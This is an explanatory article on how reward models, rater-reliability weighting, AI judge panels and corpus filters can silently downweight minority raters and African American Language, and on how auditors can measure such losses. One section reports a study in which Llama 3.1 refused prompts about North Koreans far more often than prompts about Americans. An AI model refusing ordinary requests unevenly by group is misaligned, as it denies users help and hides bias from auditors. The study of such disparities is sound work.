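Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that pretraining also affects which values a reward model favours. They compared ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They used 54 prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked possible one-word answers by reward.

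The Llama-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about agency, meaning personal achievement and independence, such as "success" and "freedom". The Gemma-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about communion, meaning relationships with others, such as "love" and "friends". One developer trained both kinds of model on the same preference data, yet the Llama version ranked "Freedom" highest and the Gemma version "Love". After pretraining alone, Llama already gave relatively high probabilities to agency words, and Gemma to communion words.

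Christian and colleagues tested whether preference data could remove the difference by training reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. With another dataset, it took about 100,000 pairs to bring Llama and Gemma close together, and that many didn't close the gap between either of them and Alibaba's Qwen. Two reward models from other researchers still differed markedly after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their training method deliberately preserved more of the original language model.

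A developer could therefore describe its raters and their instructions in full and still leave out the base model's influence on which values get high scores. The base model's name is often public, but someone would have to run tests like these to know how that choice affects the scores.

The preferences Christian and colleagues found are differences of emphasis rather than exclusions. Even for the Llama-based models, the ten highest-scoring answers included more communion words (3.7 on average) than agency words (2.3). The tests also mostly used single words, so they provide little evidence of how a reward model would score a long argument for individual freedom.

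### Whose opinions score well?

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) looked at opinions more directly by giving seven open reward models 493 survey questions from the Pew Research Center. Elle converted the models' rewards for the possible answers into percentages and compared these with the responses of 60 demographic groups in the United States.

The models largely agreed on which groups' opinions they matched best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They most closely matched people from the American South with less formal education, and people with incomes under $30,000 also ranked well. This does not fit the expectation that reward models favour the opinions of wealthy, highly educated people. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked poorly. Prompting a model to take a particular group's perspective did not remove these differences.

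The method may explain part of this pattern. If a reward model gives similar scores to every answer, the conversion produces nearly equal percentages. Those percentages will be close to the answers of groups whose members are evenly divided and far from those of groups whose members mostly answer alike, even if the model favors no answer. The study is therefore better evidence that reward models match groups unequally than that they actively mark down particular political or religious views.

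### Private reward models

The companies behind the most widely used chatbots keep their reward models private, so all these results come from open ones. Commercial reward models may do better or worse on AAL. They are probably more capable, but Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that higher-ranked reward models are not reliably less biased. Across 24 models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to avoid racial stereotypes more often (correlation 0.56), but showed a weak tendency to avoid gender stereotypes less often (−0.37).

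To predict how a penalty changes the finished chatbot, an outsider would also need to know β, the starting probabilities and any other rewards the developer used. The formula makes a large effect plausible, but none of the dialect studies here trained a chatbot on the reward models it tested and then counted how often the chatbot used AAL.

Outsiders can test finished chatbots more easily. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) took 17,479 tweets that earlier researchers had attributed to speakers of African American Language (AAL) and had Google's Gemini translate them into Mainstream English. The study then split each text into a beginning and an ending, and tested whether six open chat models preferred the AAL or the mainstream ending after each beginning. All six leaned towards the mainstream ending, even when the beginning was in AAL. In one multiple-choice test, five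 of the six followed "But I ain't doing no dishes" with "I'm going to stay in my room" instead of "Imma stay in my room". The preference for mainstream endings was strongest with grammatical patterns such as the double negative in "ain't nobody".

The tweets avoid the problem of unnatural AAL, but people wrote the AAL endings and an AI wrote the mainstream ones. This creates another problem, because AI-written text may be more predictable to language models in any dialect.

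In the accuracy tests in Elle's 2026 study, OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.5 answered 91.1% of the mainstream problems and 88.0% of the AAL versions correctly when allowed to reason step by step. All eight chat models in that test did worse on AAL overall, by 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points.

These gaps could come from pretraining, reward training or both. Someone with the model's probabilities before and after reward training could separate the two effects. Rearranging a formula from Rafailov and colleagues gives the reward as β × log(π/π_ref) plus an amount that depends only on the prompt, where π and π_ref are an answer's probabilities after and before reward training. An auditor could use these probabilities to calculate how much reward training raised or lowered the probability of an AAL answer relative to a mainstream answer to the same prompt, without seeing the reward model. Some open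 developers publish both versions of a model, but users of a closed chatbot see only its answers after training.

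## How can weighting raters by reliability silence a group?

The raters whose preferences train a reward model often disagree. MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 comparisons between two chatbot answers, has four ratings per comparison. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that raters disagreed about which answer was better in about 39% of the comparisons, not counting those where nobody had more than a slight preference.

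A developer can drop raters who fail a written test, or have an algorithm estimate each rater's reliability and weight their ratings accordingly. The algorithm can leave a whole group with no influence on any label, even if it doesn't know which group each rater belongs to.

### Dropping raters by rule

The simplest test of a rater's reliability is a question with a known answer, such as whether a text mentions a price. Someone who clicks at random will soon get one wrong, and the developer can then remove them. This is explicit exclusion, since anyone who reads the questions can see whom the developer wants to remove. But the answer key has to be right. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, gave 459 people questions from a standard reading test and examined 50 cases where the answers didn't fully match the official ones. In eight of those cases, the official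 answer was wrong and the participants were right.

Questions of opinion have no correct answers to test raters against, so developers often check whether raters agree with them instead. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired raters partly according to how often they agreed with its researchers. Such a rule is explicit, but nobody can tell from its wording which groups will fail more often. If the researchers mistake a friendly sentence in African American Language (AAL) for a rude one, applicants who speak AAL may fail for understanding it correctly. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 103 datasets on the quality of arguments. Developers had chosen raters for their consistency with experts in 18 of the datasets, and had tried to balance raters' backgrounds or opinions in only five.

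Other developers look for agreement among raters. According to *HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes preference data from Nvidia, the developers collected up to five ratings per answer and kept the three that agreed most. They also removed raters who consistently had low agreement with others. They and their contractor discarded about half of all ratings. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the developers also dropped comparisons whose three closest ratings were still far apart, partly because such a task might be "overly subjective".

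If three of five raters prefer one answer and two prefer the other, keeping only the three closest ratings will usually remove both dissenters and make the result look unanimous. Suppose 20% of all raters see some kind of answer differently from the rest, and five random raters judge each one. At least three of the five will hold the minority view only about 6% of the time, so that view will determine only about 6% of the labels. Ordinary majority voting has the same effect, even though it doesn't estimate who is reliable.

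### Estimating reliability from the votes

The Dawid–Skene procedure, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, estimates reliability without an answer key. In its simplest form it has four steps:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as a first guess at the right label.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy, p, as the share of items on which that person's vote matches the guess.
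3. Work out the labels again, giving more weight to raters with a higher p.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the labels and accuracies stop changing.

The full version keeps a probability for each possible label instead of a firm guess. It also replaces p with a table showing, for each correct label, how often the rater gives each possible label. The table reduces to p when there are two equally common labels and each rater is equally likely to mistake either one for the other.

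The weight in step 3 then follows from probability theory. A rater votes for answer A with probability p if A is right and 1 − p if B is right, so the vote multiplies the odds in favour of A by p/(1 − p). If raters make their mistakes independently, these factors multiply and their logarithms add up:

log odds of A = (sum of log(p/(1 − p)) for everyone who chose A) − (the same sum for everyone who chose B)

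A rater who is right half the time has a weight of log 1 = 0. One who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, and one who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20.

### Ten raters, two kinds of question

Imagine ten people who compare pairs of chatbot answers, shown in random order. In 62.5% of the pairs, one answer is simply better, and each person spots it 90% of the time. In the other 37.5%, one answer is in AAL and the other is in Mainstream English. Seven of the raters choose the mainstream answer 90% of the time. The other three speak AAL and choose it 10% of the time. (Real AAL speakers would differ more among themselves.)

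| | Match with consensus, ordinary pairs | Match with consensus, dialect pairs | Estimated accuracy | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each of the seven | 90% | 90% | 0.9 | 2.20 |
| Each of the three | 90% | 10% | 0.6 | 0.41 |

The 0.6 is 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1. The three raters have a combined weight of 1.22, which is less than the weight of any one of the seven. Seven people can't split evenly, so one side always has at least one more of them than the other, and the three can never make up the difference. They therefore don't change any labels on either kind of pair, and the developer would have ended up with the same data without hiring them.

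The loss also affects ordinary pairs, which the three raters judge as well as anyone else does. The next table assumes that raters make mistakes independently and that a coin toss settles ties.

| | One vote each | Weighted votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary pairs with the wrong label | 0.09% | 0.27% |
| Dialect pairs where the AAL answer wins | 6.7% | 0.27% |

When each rater has one vote, the AAL answer wins about one dialect pair in 15, which is already few for a group that makes up three in ten raters. When votes are weighted, it wins about one in 370. The procedure reaches this result almost immediately. After the first round, the three raters have an estimated accuracy of about 0.62, because their votes sometimes decided a close contest, but that is already too low for them to decide another.

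"Accuracy" here means agreement with a consensus that the seven define. Who is right can't be determined from the votes alone, because the model fits them equally well if you reverse every label and replace every p with 1 − p. The usual choice between the two versions is the one that agrees with the majority, as in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the procedure to AI judges. With seven AAL speakers and three others, the same formula would have rated the other three as less accurate.

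If more than half the pairs had involved dialect, the three raters' estimated accuracy would have fallen below 0.5, and their weights would have been negative. Their votes would then have counted against whichever answer they chose, even when they picked the better of two ordinary answers.

### Careless raters and honest dissenters

Developers still have good reason to use weights, which can greatly reduce errors for almost no money where a right answer exists. If the three raters spoke no AAL and clicked at random, their estimated accuracy would be about 0.5 and their weight about zero. With one vote each, they would raise the share of wrong labels to 1.7%, and weighting would bring it back down to 0.27%.

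Careless and fraudulent raters are also common. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, studied two datasets, one on chatbot safety and one a survey of crowd workers' opinions. The people who collected the data had used manual checks and evidence such as failed test questions to identify 15% and 19% of participants as spammers.

The procedure treats the random clickers and the AAL speakers alike: in both cases, the final labels are those of the other seven. A single accuracy for each person hides the difference between the clickers, who disagree everywhere, and the AAL speakers, who disagree mostly on dialect.

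Fleisig and colleagues tested how well three scoring methods find real spammers. The first measures a rater's average agreement with other raters. The second, CrowdTruth, also accounts for how ambiguous each item is. The third, MACE, is related to Dawid–Skene and assumes that a rater either gives the right answer or is spamming. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring raters and compared the remaining labels with those of the genuine participants. Removing more than about 5% of raters moved the average labels away from the genuine ones, and the methods often removed people who merely disagreed. On the opinion survey, no method ever classified raters more accurately than leaving everyone in.

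Most of the spammers answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out were usually too consistent rather than too random. Someone who always clicks "No" will often agree with the majority if most answers are "No", and may look more reliable than a careful dissenter. MACE caught every simulated rater of this kind in the chatbot data but did badly on the survey. The researchers used only these two datasets because none of the others among the 22 they considered had kept the spammers' answers and enough ratings per question.

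### Whose labels survive?

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) compared individual raters' labels with the majority label. In one dataset, 1,481 people had judged whether texts were positive or negative. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, White raters' average agreement with the majority was 0.42 and Black raters' was 0.37. Differences by gender and politics were not statistically significant.

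The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group, which had a standard deviation of about 0.26. Weighting would amplify the gap slightly. If the two labels were equally common, the averages would correspond to accuracies of 0.71 and 0.685, and to weights of 0.90 and 0.78. A Black rater with average agreement would have about 13% less influence than a White rater with average agreement. This effect is much smaller than in the ten-rater example, where the disagreement was much more extreme and concentrated in one kind of item.

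Pei and Jurgens found a larger gap in POPQUORN, a dataset whose raters match the US population by sex, age and race. They had 262 people rate 1,500 Reddit comments for offensiveness and compared the results with an earlier project's labels. White participants' ratings correlated at 0.66 with the old labels, while Black and Asian participants' ratings correlated at about 0.4. Sample size probably explains part of this gap, because a representative US sample has several White raters for every Black or Asian one, and an average over more people is less noisy.

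They also compared the ratings directly, without relying on the old labels. After adjustment for age, gender and education, Black participants rated the same comments about 0.29 points more offensive on a five-point scale than White participants did. A classifier that learned from mostly White raters would therefore tend to miss some of what Black readers find offensive.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, examined the same chatbot safety data as Fleisig and colleagues, in which 123 people each rated 350 conversations. For each demographic group, they trained a small model, made of readable rules, to predict what the group's majority considers unsafe. Most groups had rules that picked out conversations the group thought unsafe but the overall majority thought safe. In one such conversation, a user argued that the Earth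 is flat, and the chatbot answered kindly and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials objected to this more than older raters did.

The researchers don't claim that age or race causes such differences, and the 350 conversations include few examples of any one kind. They also found disagreement unrelated to values, because some raters had misunderstood the task and judged the user's message as well as the chatbot's reply. A developer who keeps every minority label will also keep mistakes like these.

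These studies of real raters compared groups with existing labels and didn't test learned weights. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) tested them with 150 simulated raters, a fifth of whom belonged to a minority group. Each of 500 items received five labels. As the groups disagreed on more items, Dawid–Skene, MACE and majority voting all became worse at recovering the minority's labels but stayed accurate for the majority. The simulation shows that weighting doesn't solve the problem, but not that it is worse than voting, since any method that returns one label per item must fail one of two groups with opposite views.

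### Weights in chatbot training

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, used Dawid–Skene to prepare preference data for training chatbots. Each comparison could be labelled a win for either answer or a tie. On MultiPref, the share of ties rose from 12% with equal votes to 29% with the learned reliabilities, an increase of about 1,750 comparisons. On a version of HelpSteer2, it rose from 12% to 32%. The researchers dropped all the ties, since this kind of training needs a winner, and gave less weight to any remaining pair on which reliable raters disagreed. The procedure therefore removed contested questions from the data as well as reducing the influence of some raters.

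The chatbots generally improved. With one common training method, a Llama model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. But an AI judge picks the winners on this benchmark, so the score does not measure whether the chatbot became worse for a particular group of users.

The improvement also doesn't prove that the weights measured how reliable people were. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated all the ratings listed first as one rater's, all those listed second as another's, and so on. These six positions received reliabilities between 0.48 and 0.70, and the chatbots still improved. The researchers argue that ratings in different positions differ systematically, which may be true, but a position's score doesn't measure any one person's judgement. On MultiPref, which does identify its raters, most raters with very low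 scores had rated too few comparisons for a stable estimate.

A reward model can also learn rater weights during its own training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models that give each rater a "rationality" parameter that is higher when their choices follow the shared reward more closely. A rater with consistent but different preferences would get a low value, as would one who answered at random.

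### Panels of AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to rate answers, and can weight these AI judges with the same kind of mathematics. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, uses only the ratings to estimate how strongly each judge responds to quality, then weights the judge roughly by the square of that estimate. On three benchmarks, the combined scores matched human ratings better than a plain average or Dawid–Skene did. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that weighting 18 AI judges gave more precise rankings of 45 models, especially when there were few judges or comparisons.

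Both Dawid–Skene and Ahn's method assume that judges err independently once the right answer is fixed. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* by asking nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate logically. The answer most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine carried about as much information as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent judges. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote, but the real panel reached 72%. Dawid–Skene and accuracy weights closed at most 11% of such gaps, even with access to the correct answers.

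More capable judges don't necessarily err more independently. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better answer 91–93% of the time on a standard test of preferences. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

If seven AI judges were biased against AAL and three were not, the procedure would rate the three as less reliable, as it did with human raters. None of these studies tested dialect, but they show that shared errors are common, and some reward models already score AAL lower than Mainstream English.

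Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure accuracy and find shared mistakes before choosing how to combine the votes. When they gave their automatic selector 100 human-labelled examples from each of eight factual datasets, it chose plain majority voting every time. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) also favours a plain majority for panels of 10 to 20 fairly good models, partly because more complex methods can treat noise as differences in skill. Trusted examples would help with dialect only if the people labelling them understand it.

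### What the alternatives cost

A developer can estimate each rater's accuracy separately for each topic. Ahn similarly gives an AI judge different weights for different qualities, such as coherence and relevance. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) predicts each AI judge's reliability on each individual text.

In the ten-rater example, separate estimates for each topic would restore the three AAL speakers' full weight on ordinary pairs. But on dialect pairs their estimated accuracy would be 0.1 and their weight −2.20, so each vote for an AAL answer would count as strong evidence for the mainstream one. Ahn's method allows only positive weights, so it would reduce theirs to almost zero. Topic weights would help here only if people who know AAL first labelled some dialect pairs as a starting point for the estimates. The method also needs many votes from each rater on each topic, and someone has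 to think of treating dialect as a topic.

Ivey and colleagues' method, NUTMEG, infers a separate label for each group and treats raters as less reliable only when they disagree with their own group's label. In the simulation, its estimates of raters' reliability correlated at 0.81 with their true reliability, compared with 0.58 for MACE. On real data, it improved predictions of how groups rate politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness.

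NUTMEG requires data on each rater's group and can need many ratings. When the minority made up 30% of simulated raters, five ratings per item were enough to recover 92% of its labels, but when it made up 10%, 15 ratings per item were not enough to reach that level. Using one label per group also hides disagreement within the group, which matters for AAL because some speakers prefer chatbots to reply in Mainstream English. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) therefore includes an option to keep several labels from the same group.

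Another approach is to model each rater. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, predicted individual ratings of offensive comments on a scale from 0 to 4. The average error was 0.88 using only the text, and 0.69 when they added the rater's demographics and answers to a survey about online experiences. A second model predicts which group a comment targets, so a developer can estimate how that group's members would rate it. This approach requires personal information that raters may not want to share, including religion and sexual orientation. The survey answers alone reduced the error as much as the demographics alone did, so a developer could skip some of the most sensitive questions.

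Jury learning, a method from 2022, uses predictions of this kind to simulate a jury. The developer specifies its makeup, for example six AAL speakers and six other people, and the system predicts their ratings and returns a verdict. Readers can then see whose views count and object to the choice. But Fleisig, Abebe and Klein warn that the developer may not recognise which group a text concerns, or may pick a jury that confirms their own opinion.

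Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding minority groups' rules to the majority's, so that a conversation counts as unsafe if any group's rules flag it. This would protect people who object to something others accept, but it could make matters worse for AAL, where the problem is often that outsiders object to language its speakers find ordinary.

The simplest alternative is to report the disagreement. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend publishing every rater's labels, preferably anonymously, so that others can decide how to combine them. This leaves spammers' labels in the data unless someone removes them another way, and details about raters' backgrounds could reveal who they are. Disagreement among only a few raters may also be hard to interpret. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which studied hate speech labels from three raters per post, points out that a 2–1 split might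 reflect different values or just one rater misreading the post.

A developer can also train directly on the proportions of votes. In the ten-rater example, 66% of votes on dialect pairs go to the mainstream answer and 34% to the AAL one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model that learned these proportions exactly would score the AAL answer log(0.66/0.34) ≈ 0.66 lower than the mainstream one. Reward training with β = 0.1 would then multiply the odds of the AAL answer by exp(−6.6), or about 0.0013. So a developer who keeps the disagreement in the labels would also have to change the later training, or the chatbot would still almost never write the answer that about a third of the votes favoured.

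## How can an audit find an exclusion that nobody wrote down?

An auditor with access to a developer's pipeline can look for an unwritten exclusion in six steps:

1. Keep a random sample of the texts that each stage rejects, along with their scores.
2. Label the texts by category, using a method that doesn't depend on the filter.
3. Calculate each category's retention rate and retention ratio, with a margin of error, for every stage and for the whole pipeline.
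4. Run the filter on pairs of texts that differ only in dialect or only in topic.
5. Run the pipeline again with the filter switched off.
6. Use a regression to estimate how much of a category's lower score remains after allowing for length and topic.

Steps 1 to 3 measure a loss, and steps 4 to 6 help to explain it.

### Reading the rejects

The developers of Jais 3, a family of Arabic-centred models, read samples of what their filters removed before accepting any settings, and *Jais 3* (2026) describes three faults they found this way. One rule required a minimum number of common Arabic words, but its list gave the words without vowel marks, so it rejected 56% of a collection of hadith (sayings attributed to the Prophet Muhammad) that had the vowels marked. A check for excessive capitals ignored Arabic letters, which have no capitals, so a paragraph that mentioned CNN or OPEC could fail.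 The check removed 22.4% of one news source. The list of banned words matched parts of ordinary words, such as *zabūn* ("customer"), and fixing this recovered 76.4% of the dialect documents the list had removed.

All three faults were in written rules, so the developers could correct them. Reading the material that a learned score rejected would also reveal a problem, but they would have no written rule to correct.

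The Jais developers also had ready-made categories, because their text came from separate, named sources. One shared set of rules removed 12% of a dialect corpus and 34% of a corpus with vowel marks, while rules adjusted for each source kept over 99% of both. Pages from a general web crawl have no such labels, so an auditor has to create them to find a difference like this.

Some developers publish how much each filter removed. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a method for building web corpora, includes a table for part of a 2025 crawl. Language detection removed 81% of all tokens and the rules against repetition removed 4.6%. Both are shares of the original total, so the second figure understates how strict the repetition rules were. They removed about 24% of the tokens that language detection had left. A filter's relative effect also depends on whether the auditor counts documents or tokens.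 The rule against short pages removed nearly four times as many documents as the rule about letters, but only a fifth as many tokens. Neither count shows whose writing the filters removed, so the auditor needs the texts themselves.

Storing every rejected page would be expensive, but a sample is enough if the auditor knows the sampling rates. Suppose a developer stores 1% of the rejected documents, and the auditor compares them with 10% of the documents that passed. For one category, the samples contain 100 rejected documents and 170 that passed. Each sampled rejection represents 100 documents and each sampled pass represents 10, so the filter rejected about 10,000 documents in that category and passed about 1,700. The estimated retention rate is therefore 1,700 ÷ 11,700 = 14.5%, whereas the unweighted samples would give 170 ÷ 270 = 63%. If the developer also stored the scores, the auditor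 can estimate what a different cut-off would have removed.

### When the audit drops the evidence

Researchers who test chatbots for bias often discard refusals, such as "I can't assist with that request", because they contain so little text to score. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects the results. They gave three small open models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. One set asked how the model would feel about situations such as renting a room to the person, and the other asked what action to take in settings such as housing assistance. Each set produced 360 responses, and all the confirmed refusals came from Meta's Llama 3.1.

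| Prompts | Llama's refusals, North Korean | Llama's refusals, American | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About feelings | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 | 2.15 |
| About actions | 58 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 1.76 |

An audit that drops refusals before scoring removes this difference from its data. Kashif and colleagues put the refusals back and scored them with seven common instruments: two word lists, a toxicity classifier and four language models acting as judges. None detected the disparity. Two of the judges flagged most responses of any kind, and the other two rated nearly all refusals as unbiased, since a polite refusal contains nothing offensive.

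Including the refusals therefore made the model look fairer to North Koreans. On the prompts about feelings, the Llama judge flagged responses about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as responses about Americans when the refusals were left out, and 2.03 times as often when they were included. The disparity measured with one word list grew when the refusals were included, but only because the list contained "can", which matched the "can" in "can't".

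A judge that reads one response at a time cannot tell which group the model refuses more often. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate separately, alongside any bias in the answers the model gave. Similarly, someone who studies only the finished training corpus can measure how it portrays a group, but not how much of the group's writing a filter removed.

Small technical choices can also hide a disparity. Twenty of Llama's refusals contained a curly apostrophe that the researchers' original search pattern didn't match, and all twenty were about North Koreans. Missing them would have lowered the ratio for the prompts about actions from 1.76 to 1.15.

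The study is weak evidence about how common such disparities are, because only one model refused anything. The North Korean prompts may also have triggered caution about sanctions rather than nationality bias.

### How many documents are enough?

In the WebOrganizer experiment, the filters kept 29 billion of 200 billion tokens, or 14.5%. Suppose an auditor finds the same rate in one category, with 145 survivors among 1,000 randomly chosen documents. The standard error of a proportion p in a sample of n documents is

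√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.145 × 0.855 / 1,000) ≈ 0.011

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which here is about 2.2 percentage points, so the category's true retention rate is probably between 12.3% and 16.7%. The table gives the same calculation for other sample sizes. The last column applies when the auditor knows the corpus's overall rate of 14.5% almost exactly.

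| Documents in the category | Margin of error (points) | Range for the retention ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | ±9.8 | 0.33 to 1.67 |
| 200 | ±4.9 | 0.66 to 1.34 |
| 1,000 | ±2.2 | 0.85 to 1.15 |
| 5,000 | ±1.0 | 0.93 to 1.07 |

With 1,000 documents, the auditor can rule out a large loss, but with only 50, a filter that removes most of a category's expected share could look the same as one that treats the category like any other. In their audit of filters and guardrails, Stranisci and colleagues analysed a world region only if at least 50 sentences mentioned it, and seven of the 17 regions had fewer. They used Wilson intervals, a version of this calculation that is more accurate for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%.

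Studying a rare category through random sampling requires a large sample. A dialect detector labelled 0.18% of RedPajama-v2's documents as African American Language (AAL), so a random sample would need about 560,000 documents to include 1,000 of them. An auditor can instead run the detector over the whole corpus and sample from the documents it flags, but the result then depends on the detector's accuracy.

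The formula also assumes that the documents are independent, but pages from one website tend to pass or fail together. Suppose the 1,000 documents come from 50 sites with 20 pages each, and outcomes within a site have a correlation of 0.2. The sample is then as informative as about 208 independent documents (1,000 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.2)), and the margin of error grows from 2.2 to 4.8 points.

Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, Stranisci and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 flagged 95.9% of those mentioning Central America, compared with 26.2% for other regions. The sexual-vocabulary blocklist flagged 99.3% of the Central America sentences. Rates this high might come from a few websites full of near-identical pages. If so, a Wilson interval would understate the uncertainty, because it treats every sentence as separate evidence.

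An auditor who tests many categories will also get false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, about 29 of WebOrganizer's 576 pairs of topic and format would appear affected even if the filter treated them all alike. The Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. Stranisci and colleagues used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the reported findings.

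### When the labels are wrong

Labels can come from site owners' self-descriptions, dialect detectors or a taxonomy such as WebOrganizer's. Ideally the labeller and the filter have nothing in common, because an error they share could hide a loss. WebOrganizer's labeller and FineWeb-Edu's filter don't quite meet this standard, since both were trained on annotations from Meta's Llama models. This probably matters little for broad topics, where mistakes are rare, but it could matter for a dialect that the Llama models handle badly.

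Even independent labels can hide most of a loss if many of them are wrong. Suppose a detector labels 1,000 documents as belonging to a dialect, but only 400 do. The filter keeps 5% of those 400 and the usual 14.5% of the other 600.

| | Survived | Removed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine dialect | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| Wrongly labelled | 87 | 513 | 600 |
| All documents with the label | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

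The dialect's retention rate appears to be 10.7% instead of the true 5%, so its retention ratio appears to be 10.7 ÷ 14.5 = 0.74, a fairly modest loss, instead of 5 ÷ 14.5 = 0.34. The 40% accuracy is invented, but it is within the range that AAL speakers found when they checked a detector's choices in C4.

An auditor who knows the detector's accuracy can work backwards:

(10.7 − 0.6 × 14.5) ÷ 0.4 = 5

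This correction makes the result much less certain. The margin of error on the 10.7% is about 1.9 points, and dividing by 0.4 increases it to 4.8, so the true survival rate for genuine dialect could be from almost zero to nearly 10%. The calculation also assumes that the wrongly labelled documents survive at the usual rate. If only 8% of them survived, perhaps because many were lists of search terms, the same 10.7% would mean that genuine dialect survived at (10.7 − 0.6 × 8) ÷ 0.4 ≈ 14.8%. An apparent ratio of 0.74 could therefore come from a filter that removes most of a dialect or from one that doesn't disadvantage it.

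The auditor can avoid this assumption by having people who know the dialect read one sample of the surviving documents and another of the removed ones. In the example, they would find genuine dialect in about 19% of the survivors and 43% of the removed documents. Applying those percentages to the 107 survivors and 893 removals gives the 20 and 380 in the table, whatever share of the wrongly labelled documents was removed.

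Human readers can also judge whether a text should have been removed, which a retention ratio doesn't measure. Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students read 500 sentences from their audit. The students would have kept 88.5% of the content that filters had flagged. That figure doesn't represent the filters' general error rate, because the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The students also agreed with each other only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.46.

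### From a gap to its cause

A dialect's low retention ratio could come from the length or genre of the texts rather than the dialect itself. An audit can separate these explanations by testing pairs of texts that have the same content in two dialects.

Suppose an auditor runs a filter on 1,000 such pairs. In 850 of them, both versions pass or both fail. In 100, only the Mainstream English version passes, and in 50, only the AAL version does. McNemar's test uses only these last 150 pairs and checks whether they divide more unevenly than chance would explain. The statistic is (100 − 50)² ÷ 150 ≈ 16.7, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Changing only the dialect, from Mainstream English to AAL, lowers the pass rate by five percentage points.

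In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of test for language models that decide on job, loan and university applications. For each task, a language model read 30 applications and suggested features that might influence the decision. The system then wrote versions of up to 2,500 applications with each feature emphasised or removed, and compared the decisions. It found effects of gender and race, which earlier researchers had looked for, and of Spanish fluency and formal writing, which they hadn't. Most of the effects were small. One model, for example, was four percentage points more likely to select candidates for interview if their applications indicated better Spanish.

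The researchers didn't test data filters, but the method should work on them too, since a filter also accepts or rejects each text. The hard part is changing only one thing at a time. Arcuschin and colleagues used another language model to discard features whose rewrites had altered something else. Rewrites into a dialect can also be clumsy, as AAL speakers found with the software translations used to test reward models, and a filter might score them lower for the clumsiness rather than the dialect.

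Switching the filter off, as researchers did with C4's word list, measures its effect on real text instead of specially written pairs. The results can mislead if filters overlap. Suppose language detection rejects 300 of 1,000 dialect documents, a quality score rejects 500, and 200 of these fail both, so the filters remove 600 in total. Switching off language detection recovers only 100, and switching off the quality score recovers only 300, so the two experiments account for only 400 of the 600 losses. Running each filter on its own as well would reveal the 200 that fail both.

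When experiments aren't possible, a regression can compare documents that are similar in other respects:

score = a + b × (1 if in the category, 0 if not) + c × log(length) + an adjustment for each topic

Here b is the average difference in score between documents in the category and documents of the same length and topic outside it. An average may not show a difference at the cut-off, so the auditor should also run a version that predicts whether each document passes.

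The regression measures something narrower than the retention ratio. If a group writes mostly short posts about entertainment, b could be zero even though the filter removes nearly everything the group writes. The developer would then recover more of the group's text by changing how the filter treats short posts than by changing how it treats the dialect.

### Stages that look fair one by one

In 1978, US regulators issued hiring guidelines that treat a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' selection rates as a warning sign. Suppose an auditor applies that threshold to each stage of a five-stage pipeline, and a category has a retention ratio of 0.85 at every stage. Every stage passes, but the ratio for the whole pipeline is 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44, so the category ends up with less than half its original share of the text.

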